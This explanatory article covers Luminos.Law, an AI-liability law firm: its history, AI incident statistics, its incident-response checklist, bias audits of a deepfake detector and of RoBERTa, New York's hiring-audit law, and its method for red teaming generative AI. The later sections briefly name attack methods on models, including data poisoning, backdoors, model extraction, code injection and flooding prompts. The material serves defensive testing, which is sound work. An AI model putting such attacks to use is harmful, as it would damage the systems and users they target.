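# Luminos.Law (formerly BNH.AI) and its writing on AI liability and governance

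## What was Luminos.Law, and why did it treat AI failures as a legal problem?

Luminos.Law was a small law firm in Washington, D.C., that advised companies on the legal risks of artificial intelligence. Andrew Burt, a lawyer, and Patrick Hall, a data scientist, launched it in March 2020 under the name BNH.AI. Lawyers and data scientists ran it together until ZwillGen, a Washington firm specializing in technology and privacy law, bought it at the end of 2024. The firm published a lot for its size: checklists for companies whose AI has failed, a study of past failures, methods for auditing models and testing them for bias, and commentary on new laws. Most of this writing is about AI liability, which is legal responsibility for harm or breaches of law caused by building, selling or using an AI system.

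### From BNH.AI to ZwillGen

The original name was shorthand for "Burt and Hall", as VentureBeat explained at the launch. Burt stayed on as chief legal officer of Immuta, a data security company that incubated the new firm, and Hall kept a senior product role at H2O.ai, which makes machine-learning software. BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020) puts the official launch on 19 March 2020, after just over a month of operation. Burt (2026), in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*, dates the founding to 2019. Both dates could be right if the founders set up the firm well before it opened, but the launch coverage mentions nothing earlier than February 2020.

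Hall, who is not a lawyer, could be a partner only because the firm was in Washington, D.C. Most American jurisdictions forbid lawyers to share ownership of a law firm with non-lawyers. D.C.'s Rule 5.4(b) permits it if the non-lawyer works in the firm and helps it deliver legal services. Burt told reporters that D.C. was the only place in the country with such a rule. That was a fair description in March 2020, but Utah's Supreme Court opened a trial scheme for non-lawyer ownership that August, and Arizona's abolished the ban from January 2021. The firm's description of itself in Teckedin's *BNH.AI* (2021) more cautiously calls Washington "the first place" to allow co-ownership. But Brenda Leong, by then a partner, was still calling D.C. the only such US jurisdiction in a December 2022 interview with Murph (2022), *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE*.

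That interview shows that the firm was still called BNH.AI on 19 December 2022. Brennen's 2023 post, *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, refers to "Luminos.Law (formerly BNH.AI)", so the firm changed its name between the two, probably in 2023.

By then the firm was also building software, and in April 2024 Burt spun that side off as a separate company, LuminosAI. In *AI legal risk company spins off from DC law firm*, Dino (2024) reports his two reasons: the products needed a dedicated development team and outside investment, which professional rules do not let a law firm accept. The exception in Rule 5.4(b) covers a data scientist who works on the firm's cases, but not a venture fund that wants a return. LuminosAI had already raised $1.7 million in 2023, in a round led by Bloomberg Beta.

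The law firm lasted eight more months. Its sale to ZwillGen closed on 31 December 2024, according to Andrews's *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, and ZwillGen (2025) announced it on 8 January. The announcement gave no price, as Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025) noted. Leong, then the managing partner, became director of ZwillGen's new AI Division. The sale did not include LuminosAI. Burt stayed with the software company and became a legal adviser to the division, according to JDJournal's *ZwillGen Expands into AI and Privacy Law with Strategic Acquisition* (2025).

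### The founding argument

Burt's case for an AI law firm began with scale. A handful of data scientists can build a model that makes decisions about millions of people, and a mistake in it affects all of them. He told BigDATAwire that AI "scales power and centralizes power", so whatever makes a system valuable also makes it a liability. He expected class actions, most of which would settle. He sorted the liabilities into fairness, privacy and security. Interpretability, the ability to see why a model gave the answer it did, applied to all three, since a company that cannot interpret its model will struggle to know which liabilities it is incurring.

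The firm also tried to bridge the gap between data scientists and lawyers by putting both on the same team early. Data scientists know how the model works but not which laws it might break, while lawyers know the laws but cannot follow the statistics, and tend to hear about the model when somebody complains. Burt described this gap to Vanian (2021) in *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*. He repeated Hall's remark that lawyers feel they have accomplished something when they sit in a room and talk, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody wrote code in a meeting. In O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), Burt and Hall wrote that it is "never too early" to bring legal and compliance staff into an AI project.

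None of this depended on new AI statutes. Burt complained to VentureBeat that people discuss AI law as though starting from nothing, and pointed to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of models in banking. Leong made the same point about civil rights law, saying that a company that uses a model in hiring, lending or housing has to comply with decades of precedent.

The argument about scale is hard to fault. Burt also claimed that liability had become the biggest barrier to AI adoption, but he based this on his own conversations with clients, and he was selling a remedy for it. Hall and Burt, writing in *Cyber Defense Magazine*, drew their lessons on incident response from plans they had drafted for customers. They gave away a sample plan under a licence that lets others adapt it but forbids commercial reuse. In 2026 ZwillGen and LuminosAI were still selling incident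 response plans in a joint package. An adviser can profit from good advice, but the firm's statements about how often and how badly AI fails need some support from sources other than its clients.

### Counting the failures

The nearest thing to such support is *When AI Fails*, a 2021 white paper. BNH.AI worked on the analysis with IQT Labs, a research arm of In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies. The paper covers AI incidents, events in which an AI system's failure, or an attack on it, causes or threatens harm. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide presentation for IQT, the sample held 169 media-reported incidents from 1988 to 2021. Of these, 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved, which leaves eight or nine attacks in 33 years.

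The unintentional failures included:

- data drift, where live data moves away from the data the model learned from
- discrimination
- unauthorized decisions
- opaqueness
- user error

The intentional failures were data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), backdoors and trojans (hidden behaviour someone plants in a model), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and membership inference (working out whether a given person's record was in the training data).

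The 95% figure suited the firm's argument. Traditional incident response is designed to deal with intruders. If 95% of AI failures involve no intruder, a company's security plan will not cover most of them, and the company needs a different plan. Burt and Hall had been arguing this since 2020, before they had the figure.

The 95% figure is a share of the incidents that reached the press, so attacks could be undercounted, by an amount nobody can estimate from this sample. A wrongful arrest makes the news, but when someone quietly copies a bank's model through its public interface, there is no victim to call a reporter, and a bank that notices has good reasons to say nothing. No one can turn the 169 incidents into a failure rate either without knowing how many AI systems were running between 1988 and 2021, and for how long. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, acknowledged this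 limit of incident collections in general in a talk abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), where he wrote that incidents in isolation offer little insight into the probability of recurrence. In the same document, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University adds that incident records rely on second-hand accounts and lack detail about the systems themselves. That makes the sorting of incidents less reliable too, because a journalist may not know whether a model drifted or was biased from the start.

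Elsewhere the founders used a much larger number. Their O'Reilly article cites "at least 1,200 reports" of AI incidents, and their *Cyber Defense Magazine* article cites "over 1,000 public reports". *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry* (Heires, 2020), citing Burt, instead gives 1,000 *incidents* in the database of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit consortium. This is wrong, or at least very misleading. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, an item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the database held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents when the Partnership launched it to the public, or about fifteen articles per incident. A count of over 1,000 press reports is therefore consistent with 169 incidents, but 1,000 is too high by an order of magnitude as a count of failures.

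The sample also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT. In a more recent, automatically classified breakdown from the AI Incident Database, malicious actors and misuse are the largest group, with 283 incidents, followed by system failures and limitations with 261 and discrimination and toxicity with 219. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved. This doesn't quite refute the 2021 finding, because the categories differ. A fraudster who makes a deepfake is using a working AI system to attack a person, whereas *When AI Fails* was mainly concerned with attacks on the AI system itself. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists these as different kinds of intentional harm. Still, AI harm has changed too much since 2021 for "95% unintentional" to describe it in general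 today.

### The incident response checklist

BNH.AI had already published its advice on what to do when a model fails, as a free checklist on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2020. The checklist starts with a page of liability questions, then follows the six phases used in cybersecurity (preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery, lessons learned). Hall and Burt describe their approach as a blend of model risk management, which banks use to guard against failures by documenting, testing and monitoring models, and incident response, which computer security teams use to deal with attacks. They thought neither was sufficient alone, because the banking practices do not specifically cover security and are too expensive for a small company, while a company following security guidance can miss an attack that looks like heavy but ordinary use of a prediction service.

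The contents are bare tick-boxes, so an invented example helps. Suppose a lender trained a credit model on applications from 2016 to 2019, and the model approves 5,000 of the 10,000 applications it handles each month. In 2020 many people's working hours become irregular, and so do their bank deposits. The model counts irregular deposits against applicants. Approvals fall to 4,200 a month, and they fall most among Black and Hispanic applicants, who in this example hold more of the jobs with irregular hours. Nobody has changed the code or attacked the system.

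**Liability triage.** The first question in *Getting Started* (2020) is whether the event counts as an "incident" under the company's own plans. If the lender copied its definition from the security team, the event may not qualify, and the triage ends. Burt and Hall's O'Reilly article defines an incident far more broadly, as any model behaviour that could cause harm, expected or not. The lender has an incident under that definition. Responders then work out the deadlines for containing it and for telling outsiders, whether staff and vendors followed reasonable standards, whether the company's practice matched its privacy policies and consumer notices, and whether sensitive data was involved. The list of sensitive matters includes credit decisions, health information and biometrics.

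**Preparation.** Most of *Phase I* (2020) is work the lender should have done a year earlier. It calls for a severity scale, named people with authority to act across all the lender's IT systems, offline backups, a way for applicants to appeal, a way for staff to override the model, and a "kill switch". It also calls for a file recording the model's normal behaviour and the estimated cost of disconnecting it. Without a record that the approval rate is normally 50%, the lender couldn't tell that 42% is unusual. The checklist has no formula for severity, but the O'Reilly article borrows one from banking, which defines materiality as the impact of an error multiplied by its probability. Here the error is already happening, so the probability is close to one, and the impact is up to 800 lost approvals a month. A working appeals process would reduce that impact, which is why Burt and Hall count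 preparedness as part of severity.

**Identification.** The tests in *Phase II* (2020) include comparing current inputs and predictions with past ones, which would quickly expose the drift in deposits. A disparate impact analysis, which looks for a neutral-seeming practice that burdens one legally protected group more than others, would find the racial pattern. Residual analysis, which compares predictions with outcomes, would help less. The errors that matter most here are wrongful rejections, and the lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Responders then label the event an AI failure or an AI attack. This one is a failure involving both data drift and discrimination.

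Containment, the first step in *Phase III* (2020), means following a choice the company should have made in advance between "Watch and Learn" and "Disrupt and Disconnect". The choice makes most sense when there is an attacker. If someone is sending thousands of queries to copy the model, the company can leave the connection open and study the method, or cut it and lose track of the attacker. With drift there is no opponent to study. Watching gives the company time to diagnose the problem, but each month up to 800 more people are denied a loan, now with the lender's knowledge. The lawyers and the sales department would probably prefer different options, so BNH.AI's advice to settle the matter beforehand, with a procedure for exceptions, seems to me common sense, but the checklist contains no criteria for choosing.

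In the rest of the phase, responders determine the incident's scope by checking whether other systems use the model's output, looking closely at applicants near the approval threshold, and testing whether appeals work. They then assess legal exposure under fairness, security, privacy and a remaining category that includes contracts, warranties and "previously generated documentation". An email in which an analyst flagged the falling approvals in May would belong in that last category. The phase ends with a list of parties to tell "if necessary or appropriate", including the FBI, federal regulators, state attorneys general, customers and AI incident databases. The lender would not need to tell the FBI, but its lawyers would have to think hard about whether to tell the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

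**Eradication.** Under *Phase IV* (2020), the lender first preserves the evidence by copying the affected systems, keeping the training data and scoring software, and recording a digital fingerprint of each file so that it can later show that nobody altered it. Then it shuts the model down or replaces it with business rules, human caseworkers, a trusted benchmark model or an earlier model that used to perform well. The earlier model is a bad choice here because it probably learned from the same years and would drift the same way. BNH.AI guards against this by requiring responders to test the replacement for the problem that caused the incident. Our lender therefore uses simple rules and human review.

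In incident response generally, recovery means returning a repaired system to service and watching for the problem to return. *Phase VI* (2020) covers the lessons learned afterward, when the company catalogues what happened, compares its earlier legal analysis with the actual incident, updates its response plan and rehearses the new version in a tabletop exercise.

The case shows that the checklist is strong in bringing in lawyers on the first page and in treating a model failure as an emergency even when nobody attacked the model. It helps less with judgement calls, because it sets no threshold for how much drift counts as an incident or how large a racial gap should prompt a call to a regulator. Much of the forensic advice also assumes that the company owns the machines, but a business that rents a language model through a vendor's interface cannot copy the memory of the vendor's machines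 or seize their hard drives.

### IQT's guidebook and the 2026 workshop

IQT continued the work with an *AI Incident Response Guidebook* in 2024, intended to connect ordinary security response with response to AI failures. Brennen's slides list nine topics for a company's policy. Several repeat the 2020 checklist: who takes part, how to preserve a chain of custody, how to communicate, and who revises the plan. "Surveillance vs. interdiction" is a new name for the earlier choice between watching and disconnecting. Other topics are more specific than before. IQT wants written procedures for reproducing and verifying an incident, and it lists the person who decides during an incident separately from the person accountable for the response.

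The most useful addition is the short-term containment plan. Brennen reasons that AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the company has to do something with the system in the meantime. IQT therefore wants every AI system to have such a plan before deployment. For the lender, six weeks of diagnosis with the model running would mean up to 1,200 lost approvals. A plan to switch to manual review if approvals fell by five points would have prevented most of those losses and supplied the kind of threshold that the checklist lacks.

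Brennen presented this work at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slides list BNH.AI as a collaborator on the 2021 analysis and present the guidebook as IQT's own. They also advertise a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector during a geopolitical crisis, a scenario similar to one of IQT's real audits. In NIST's opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) ask whether existing guidance is sufficient and list the guidebook among the existing resources.

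Speakers at the workshop disagreed about how well existing guidance fits AI. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued in his abstract that responding to AI incidents follows the same planning cycle, with new assets and failure modes. This is close to Hall and Burt's view in 2020 that AI is still just software and that existing plans can cover it. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike thought traditional methods were poorly suited to AI infrastructure that is short-lived and often keeps no logs.

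NIST's proposal uses different categories from BNH.AI's. Raunak and Cihon put attacks on AI systems in one category and both malicious use and malfunction in another, so a deliberate deepfake and accidental drift are classed together. IQT's definition of an incident requires "undesirable or unexpected behavior" by the AI system. A deepfake generator used by a fraudster behaves as its user wants, so a company following the guidebook might not treat the fraud as an incident.

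## How did the firm audit models and test them for bias?

The firm based its bias tests on American discrimination law, under which courts and regulators have compared outcomes between groups for decades. Its founders, Burt and Hall, also wrote federal guidance on AI bias with four co-authors, signing it as BNH.AI. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published as NIST Special Publication 1270, sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human categories.

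Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work and can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Statistical bias arises when the data do not represent the people the model will judge, or when the model performs poorly on data unlike its training data. Human bias is in the thinking of the people who design a system or act on its output. A hiring model can have all three. If a company has mostly promoted men, the model learns from that history, the small number of women in the data makes predictions about women less accurate, and a busy recruiter may accept the scores without question. According to the guide, organizations concentrate on statistical bias and neglect the other two kinds. NIST described the guide's wider view of bias as the main change from the 2021 draft.

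The authors added the legal passage after public comments on the draft. It distinguishes disparate impact, which the firm's incident checklist already tested for, from disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse than similar people because of race, sex or another protected trait. American courts and regulators have no agreed way to measure either. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice, or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

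Schwartz and colleagues also warn that comparing groups can miss discrimination against disabled people. Software that scores speech in video interviews may reject an applicant with a stammer who could do the job well, even if disabled applicants score as well as others on average. The guide is voluntary, and NIST states that it sets no legal standard and provides no defence, so a company could follow all of it and still lose in court.

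### The impact ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If an employer's software passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. Federal hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The software falls below that threshold, but the employer has not necessarily broken the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

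The ratio doesn't account for chance. If the software had passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be 0.67, which looks worse, but a gap of two people could easily be luck. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, pass rates of 60% and 57% give a ratio of 0.95, which looks fine, but the gap is much too large to be chance. The second result would worry a court that looks only for statistical significance, but probably not one that also requires practical significance.

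In *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, a set of slides for a Philadelphia Federal Reserve workshop, Hall and Burt (2022) divide each protected group's selection rate by that of a fixed control group (White people or men) instead of by the highest group's rate. The ratio can then exceed 1, so they accept anything from 0.8 to 1.25 and prefer 0.9 to 1.11. They also use a t-test to check whether chance could explain the difference between two groups' averages. They compute the same kind of ratio for accuracy and error rates, because a model can select two groups equally often and still make more mistakes about one of them.

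Lenders have used such measures for much longer than AI companies have. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the American financial industry. Every institution covered by fair lending law had a team to test for discrimination, but the methods varied widely. Some used impact ratios. One institution compared a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate, and saw little risk if the model did not widen the existing gap. When a model failed, most lenders looked for a fairer one by removing one input at a time and retraining, while a few built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed almost as well.

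Regulators' routine examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. One interviewee said that without the legal risk the institution "wouldn't even do this review". But many lenders also feared that using data on race to build a model would count as disparate treatment, so they kept that data, and sometimes the test results, from modelers. An engineer said modelers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. BNH.AI wanted lawyers and data scientists on one team from the start, but legal caution at these institutions keeps modelers and bias testers apart.

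Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its equal credit regulation, but Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact.

### FakeFinder

Outsiders can see how the firm audited models from two audits it did with IQT Labs. Fischer reports in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that IQT was the only client auditing AI so openly and that other clients often resisted audits, so this evidence comes from an unusually cooperative client.

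The first audit examined FakeFinder, a prototype that some of IQT's own staff had built from six outside models to predict whether a video is a deepfake. Brennen and Ashley led the audit between July and September 2021 and describe it in *AI Assurance*. They used an ethics framework for American intelligence agencies but could not answer all its questions in three months, so they concentrated on ethics, user experience, bias and cybersecurity.

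According to IQT Labs, Burt and Hall of BNH.AI advised on a legally defensible method of testing for bias, and the firm then tested two of the six detectors. The videos had no demographic labels, so IQT's team assigned race and sex by eye to a small sample. The team acknowledged that this might add bias and that the people might describe themselves differently. Face swaps also made it unclear whose race to record, because they put one person's face on another's body. The firm tested one detector with labels for the face and again with labels for the body, got similar results, and used only face labels for the other.

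The results in Hall and Burt's slides match IQT's account of the second detector, NTech. The impact ratio here compares how often the detector called a video fake. A false positive is a real video that it called fake, and a false negative is a deepfake that it missed.

| Comparison | Impact ratio | False-positive ratio | False-negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
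| Black to White | 0.821 | 0 | 3.488 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 0 | 0 |
| Women to men | 1.035 | undefined | 2.276 |

Both IQT and the firm stressed the first false-positive figure, under which East Asian faces had 644% of the false-positive rate of White faces. The relative gap is large, but both rates were low. Judging from other ratios in the slides, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.5% of real videos with White faces and about 3% of those with East Asian faces. In a small sample, that could mean a handful of videos. The figure for women is undefined because the detector made no false positives for men, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

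The four-fifths rule seems to have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. South Asian faces failed it with both detectors, and IQT suspected that the sample contained too few of them. Hall and Burt took the South Asian ratio of 0.694 to mean that the detector would catch 694 South Asian deepfakes for every 1,000 White ones. But if the slides all describe the same run, the detector missed no South Asian deepfakes and flagged no real South Asian videos. In that case, the ratio was low only because a smaller share of the South Asian videos than of the White ones was fake. Black faces passed at 0.821, although the detector missed about 7% of the deepfakes with Black faces, compared with 2% of those with White faces.

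The rule comes from hiring, where nobody knows for certain who would have done the job well, so comparing selection rates is a reasonable substitute for comparing errors. An auditor of a deepfake detector can compare errors directly, because every video is either real or fake. Hall and Burt also made this comparison and concluded that the error ratios pointed to problems. The detector also looked worse on separate test data, where its scores for correctly identified deepfakes differed by about 11% between White and Black faces and by about the same between men and women. IQT recommended reducing the bias and testing the other four detectors.

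The choice of American racial categories is another weakness in a tool meant for intelligence work. IQT and the firm, by then called Luminos.Law, later turned the case into a role-play for military students. An NDU Press article (2025) about the exercise warns that such categories can hide important differences within and between foreign populations.

In the audit's most useful finding, which required no bias statistics, Brennen and Ashley concluded that FakeFinder's five detectors, which came from a Facebook competition, had learned from data in which "fake" meant a face swap. Users could not learn this from the tool's interface or documentation, so an analyst could have checked a video doctored in some other way and wrongly believed it was real. Fischer writes that the tool could reliably identify only face swaps, a slightly stronger claim than Brennen and Ashley's, who said they could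 not tell which other fakes it would catch. They also found security weaknesses that ordinary software practice would have prevented.

Hall and Burt define an audit as an official exercise by independent parties. This was instead an internal review of a colleague's tool, with an outside law firm running some of the tests. The reviewers were still willing to publish embarrassing results.

### RoBERTa

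IQT then audited RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. BNH.AI had a smaller role this time. It worked with IQT Labs (2022) to define general categories of bias and write a high-level testing plan, and IQT's larger team of data scientists ran the tests.

The team checked whether a multilingual version of the model could pick out people's names in text. They took 13 English-language novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, and replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages, so that Anne of Green Gables might become Анастасия. Then they divided the share of each language's names that the model found by the share it found in English. They counted a gap as bias only if it broke the four-fifths rule, according to IQT's *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*.

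The team had expected to find bias and was frustrated when the model passed in language after language. Its performance fell below the threshold only in Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in Taiwan and absent from the model's training data. The team inferred that the model was recognizing familiar groups of letters more than grammar or context. Adding "son" to the end of a Spanish name made the model better at spotting the name, while unfamiliar letter groups made it worse, a weakness someone could exploit.

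IQT chose the four-fifths rule because it was a more stringent standard for bias than the small differences other researchers had relied on. Under the rule, only a larger gap counts as bias, so a model passes more easily. If RoBERTa had found 90% of English names, it could have found only 73% of Armenian ones and still passed. Lawyers use the rule to decide which gaps deserve a closer look, but IQT treated passing it as showing that there was no bias.

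IQT got a different result when it had a related version of RoBERTa complete a sentence about what a named person was carefully holding, then used a second model to classify the sentence's tone. Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names tended to produce negative sentences. IQT wondered whether a model like this, if an employer used it to judge applicants, would rank people with rare names near the bottom.

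FakeFinder had an interface and a purpose, but RoBERTa is a component that a programmer might put into almost anything, so the team had to invent uses for it before testing it. This was one reason to doubt whether anyone can audit a model apart from its use. Brennen told Fischer that judging RoBERTa's ethics was like judging the ethics of a hammer. She concluded that auditors can examine some properties of a model in the abstract, but need to know its use to assess the risks from end to end. IQT planned to focus its later audits on complete tools.

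Fischer's other doubt is how many languages an auditor should test, since the team tried more than a dozen before finding a weakness and the world has over 7,000. Brennen had deliberately kept the audits small because a company under pressure to release a product will not wait for an endless one. Knowing how a model will be used would also help here, since an agency that reads documents from northern Taiwan needs to test Saisiyat and a bank in Ohio probably doesn't.

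### New York City's Local Law 144

Hall and Burt warned in their 2022 slides that audits without clear standards often become marketing exercises, and noted that New York City was writing audits into law anyway. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

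The auditor, who must be independent, reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calls this a disparate impact audit instead of a bias audit because it covers only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

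If a tool scores applicants instead of passing or failing them, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at Luminos.Law, told Fleischer-Black in *NYC AI Audit Law* that this formula was new to the law and barely tested. The formula could miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of their rates is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top ten applicants and all ten are men.

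Fleischer-Black found only five companies with published audits by September 2023. Three had large applicant pools and no ratio below 0.8. The Hartford, an insurer, had two pools of about 140 applicants each, and its auditor warned that ratios from such small numbers "may be volatile or meaningless".

Many employers avoided publishing by arguing that the law did not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Kumarasamy thought many companies could reasonably claim that their tools did not meet this test. But he conceded that recruiters often never read the lowest-ranked applications. The tool has in effect made the decision for those applicants, so the companies' position is harder to defend than he suggested. He had also seen companies discuss whether to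 stop using AI tools for jobs in the city, though he did not know if any had.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company without a published audit is ignoring the law or is not covered by it. Most of the published audits reported no breach of the four-fifths rule, but many tools could fail it once the researchers accounted for applicants who had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.83. If another 20 women left the question blank and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.69.

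The city did little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that published no audit.

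*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, which prepares bias audits, also describes DCWP's response. The agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but refused to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Bank examiners can inspect a lender without a complaint, which largely explains why bias testing is routine in lending but patchy in New York hiring.

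DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

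## How did the firm red team generative AI, and can the results be kept confidential?

Luminos.Law used red teaming to test generative AI systems, deliberately stress-testing them to find harmful or unlawful outputs. An auditor can check a hiring tool by counting the scores or passes it gives to different groups, but a chatbot can produce almost any text, so it has no fixed set of outcomes to count. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into a particular network or building. The term is less clearly defined in AI, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, but many people use it for testers trying to make a model produce something its developer does not want.

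### Ranking harms by liability

Burt (2024) described the firm's method in *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2024. The company starts by judging how risky the system is, because riskier systems need more testing and often need outside testers. It then picks a team, ranks the harms to look for, attacks the system by hand and with automated tools, and documents everything. Manual testing lets people follow up odd answers, and automated tools can try thousands of variations on one question. The attacks include injecting code and overwhelming the model with content.

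Burt calls the harms on the list "degradation objectives", a confusing name, since the company is trying to avoid them. ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), his own summary of the article, defines them as the harms most likely to cause the greatest liability. Luminos.Law published a fuller guide that June, now on its buyer's website as ZwillGen's *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024). The guide defines them as "the most concerning harms the system might cause", which differs slightly because a chatbot that gives callous advice to a grieving user may do real harm without breaking any law.

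In practice the guide leans towards liability. It puts false statements and damage to reputation in a leftover category, and justifies testing for them partly because they can attract regulators. The company has to rank the harms because nobody can test for everything, and the guide says generative systems are "guaranteed to behave in unintended ways". It wants lawyers, data scientists, project managers, procurement staff and the business units using the system to help write the list. These are the objectives it describes in most detail:

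| Objective | What testers look for | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: outputs | Text, code or images too close to protected work | Infringement claims; the permissible degree of similarity was unsettled in 2024 |
| Copyright: training data | Signs that the model learned from data the company meant to exclude | Infringement claims; fair use was unsettled and may not help with trademarks or patents |
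| Personal information | Non-public details that could identify someone | Privacy law, covering both outputs and training without consent |
| Location | A model that works out where users are without their consent | Privacy law and broken promises to users |
| Bias | Outputs that disadvantage or misrepresent a demographic group | Discrimination law |
| Deceptive practices | Behaviour that contradicts the company's policies, marketing or interface | Action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

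Companies had already lost products because of some of these risks. The guide mentions a South Korean chatbot that went offline after it exposed personal information in conversations, and a 2021 case in which the FTC forced a company to stop using a model trained on personal data without consent. For bias, it cites the RoBERTa audit.

### Testing a chatbot for location

To illustrate the guide's location objective, suppose a restaurant chain is about to launch a chatbot, and its privacy policy says the chatbot cannot tell where users are. The guide warns that many models with such limits will still give directions to the nearest McDonald's.

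Thousands of customers will use the chatbot, so the chain hires outside testers. Its lawyer notices that the policy may be false, which would be a deceptive practice, and that the chain may be using location data without consent. The team therefore puts location near the top of its list and writes a precise objective: the chatbot must not reveal or use a location the customer has not given it.

Two testers, one in Denver and one in Boston, open new accounts and ask a chatbot where they can get lunch nearby. If each gets restaurants in the right city, the chatbot probably isn't guessing. The testers also have to exclude conversations in which they revealed their location, for example by mentioning a local airport. A program then sends 1,000 versions of the question from several cities, and 40 replies use the right location, a failure rate of 4%. Because the team recorded every prompt, reply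 and software version, an engineer can see that all 40 came through the mobile app, which attaches the phone's network address to each message.

The engineers could remove the address, or the lawyers could rewrite the policy to disclose that the chatbot estimates location. A new policy would address the deception but might not resolve the question of consent, so someone who knows privacy law needs to help the company choose.

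Suppose the engineers remove the address, and the chatbot then passes all 300 new tests. If the true failure rate were still 1%, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided that its questions resemble those of real customers. Although a red team can prove that a fault exists, it can't prove that there are none. If customers ask 20,000 such questions a day, a failure rate of 0.5% would still mean 100 failures a day.

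### Competitors and critics

Most of these steps are standard. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, also has companies assemble a team, set objectives, write attack prompts and analyse the outputs. The emphasis on law was more distinctive, but the global firm DLA Piper launched a "legal red teaming" service around the time of Luminos.Law's guide. In its original white paper, DLA Piper argued that ordinary users are much more likely than attackers to trigger harmful answers. The restaurant chatbot is an example, since the customer wanted lunch and was not trying to attack the system.

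DLA Piper's lawyers question the system themselves and judge its answers against the law. The firm has an alliance with Scale AI for technical attacks, whereas Luminos.Law had both lawyers and data scientists on staff. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) reports on work for very large companies, including tests of a shopping assistant and of chatbots for patients and doctors. Its most useful finding is that testing often shows safeguards have broken after changes that engineers said did not affect them, such as replacing the model that writes summaries. The remedy is to test again at each milestone, and Luminos.Law's guide also treats red teaming as continuing work.

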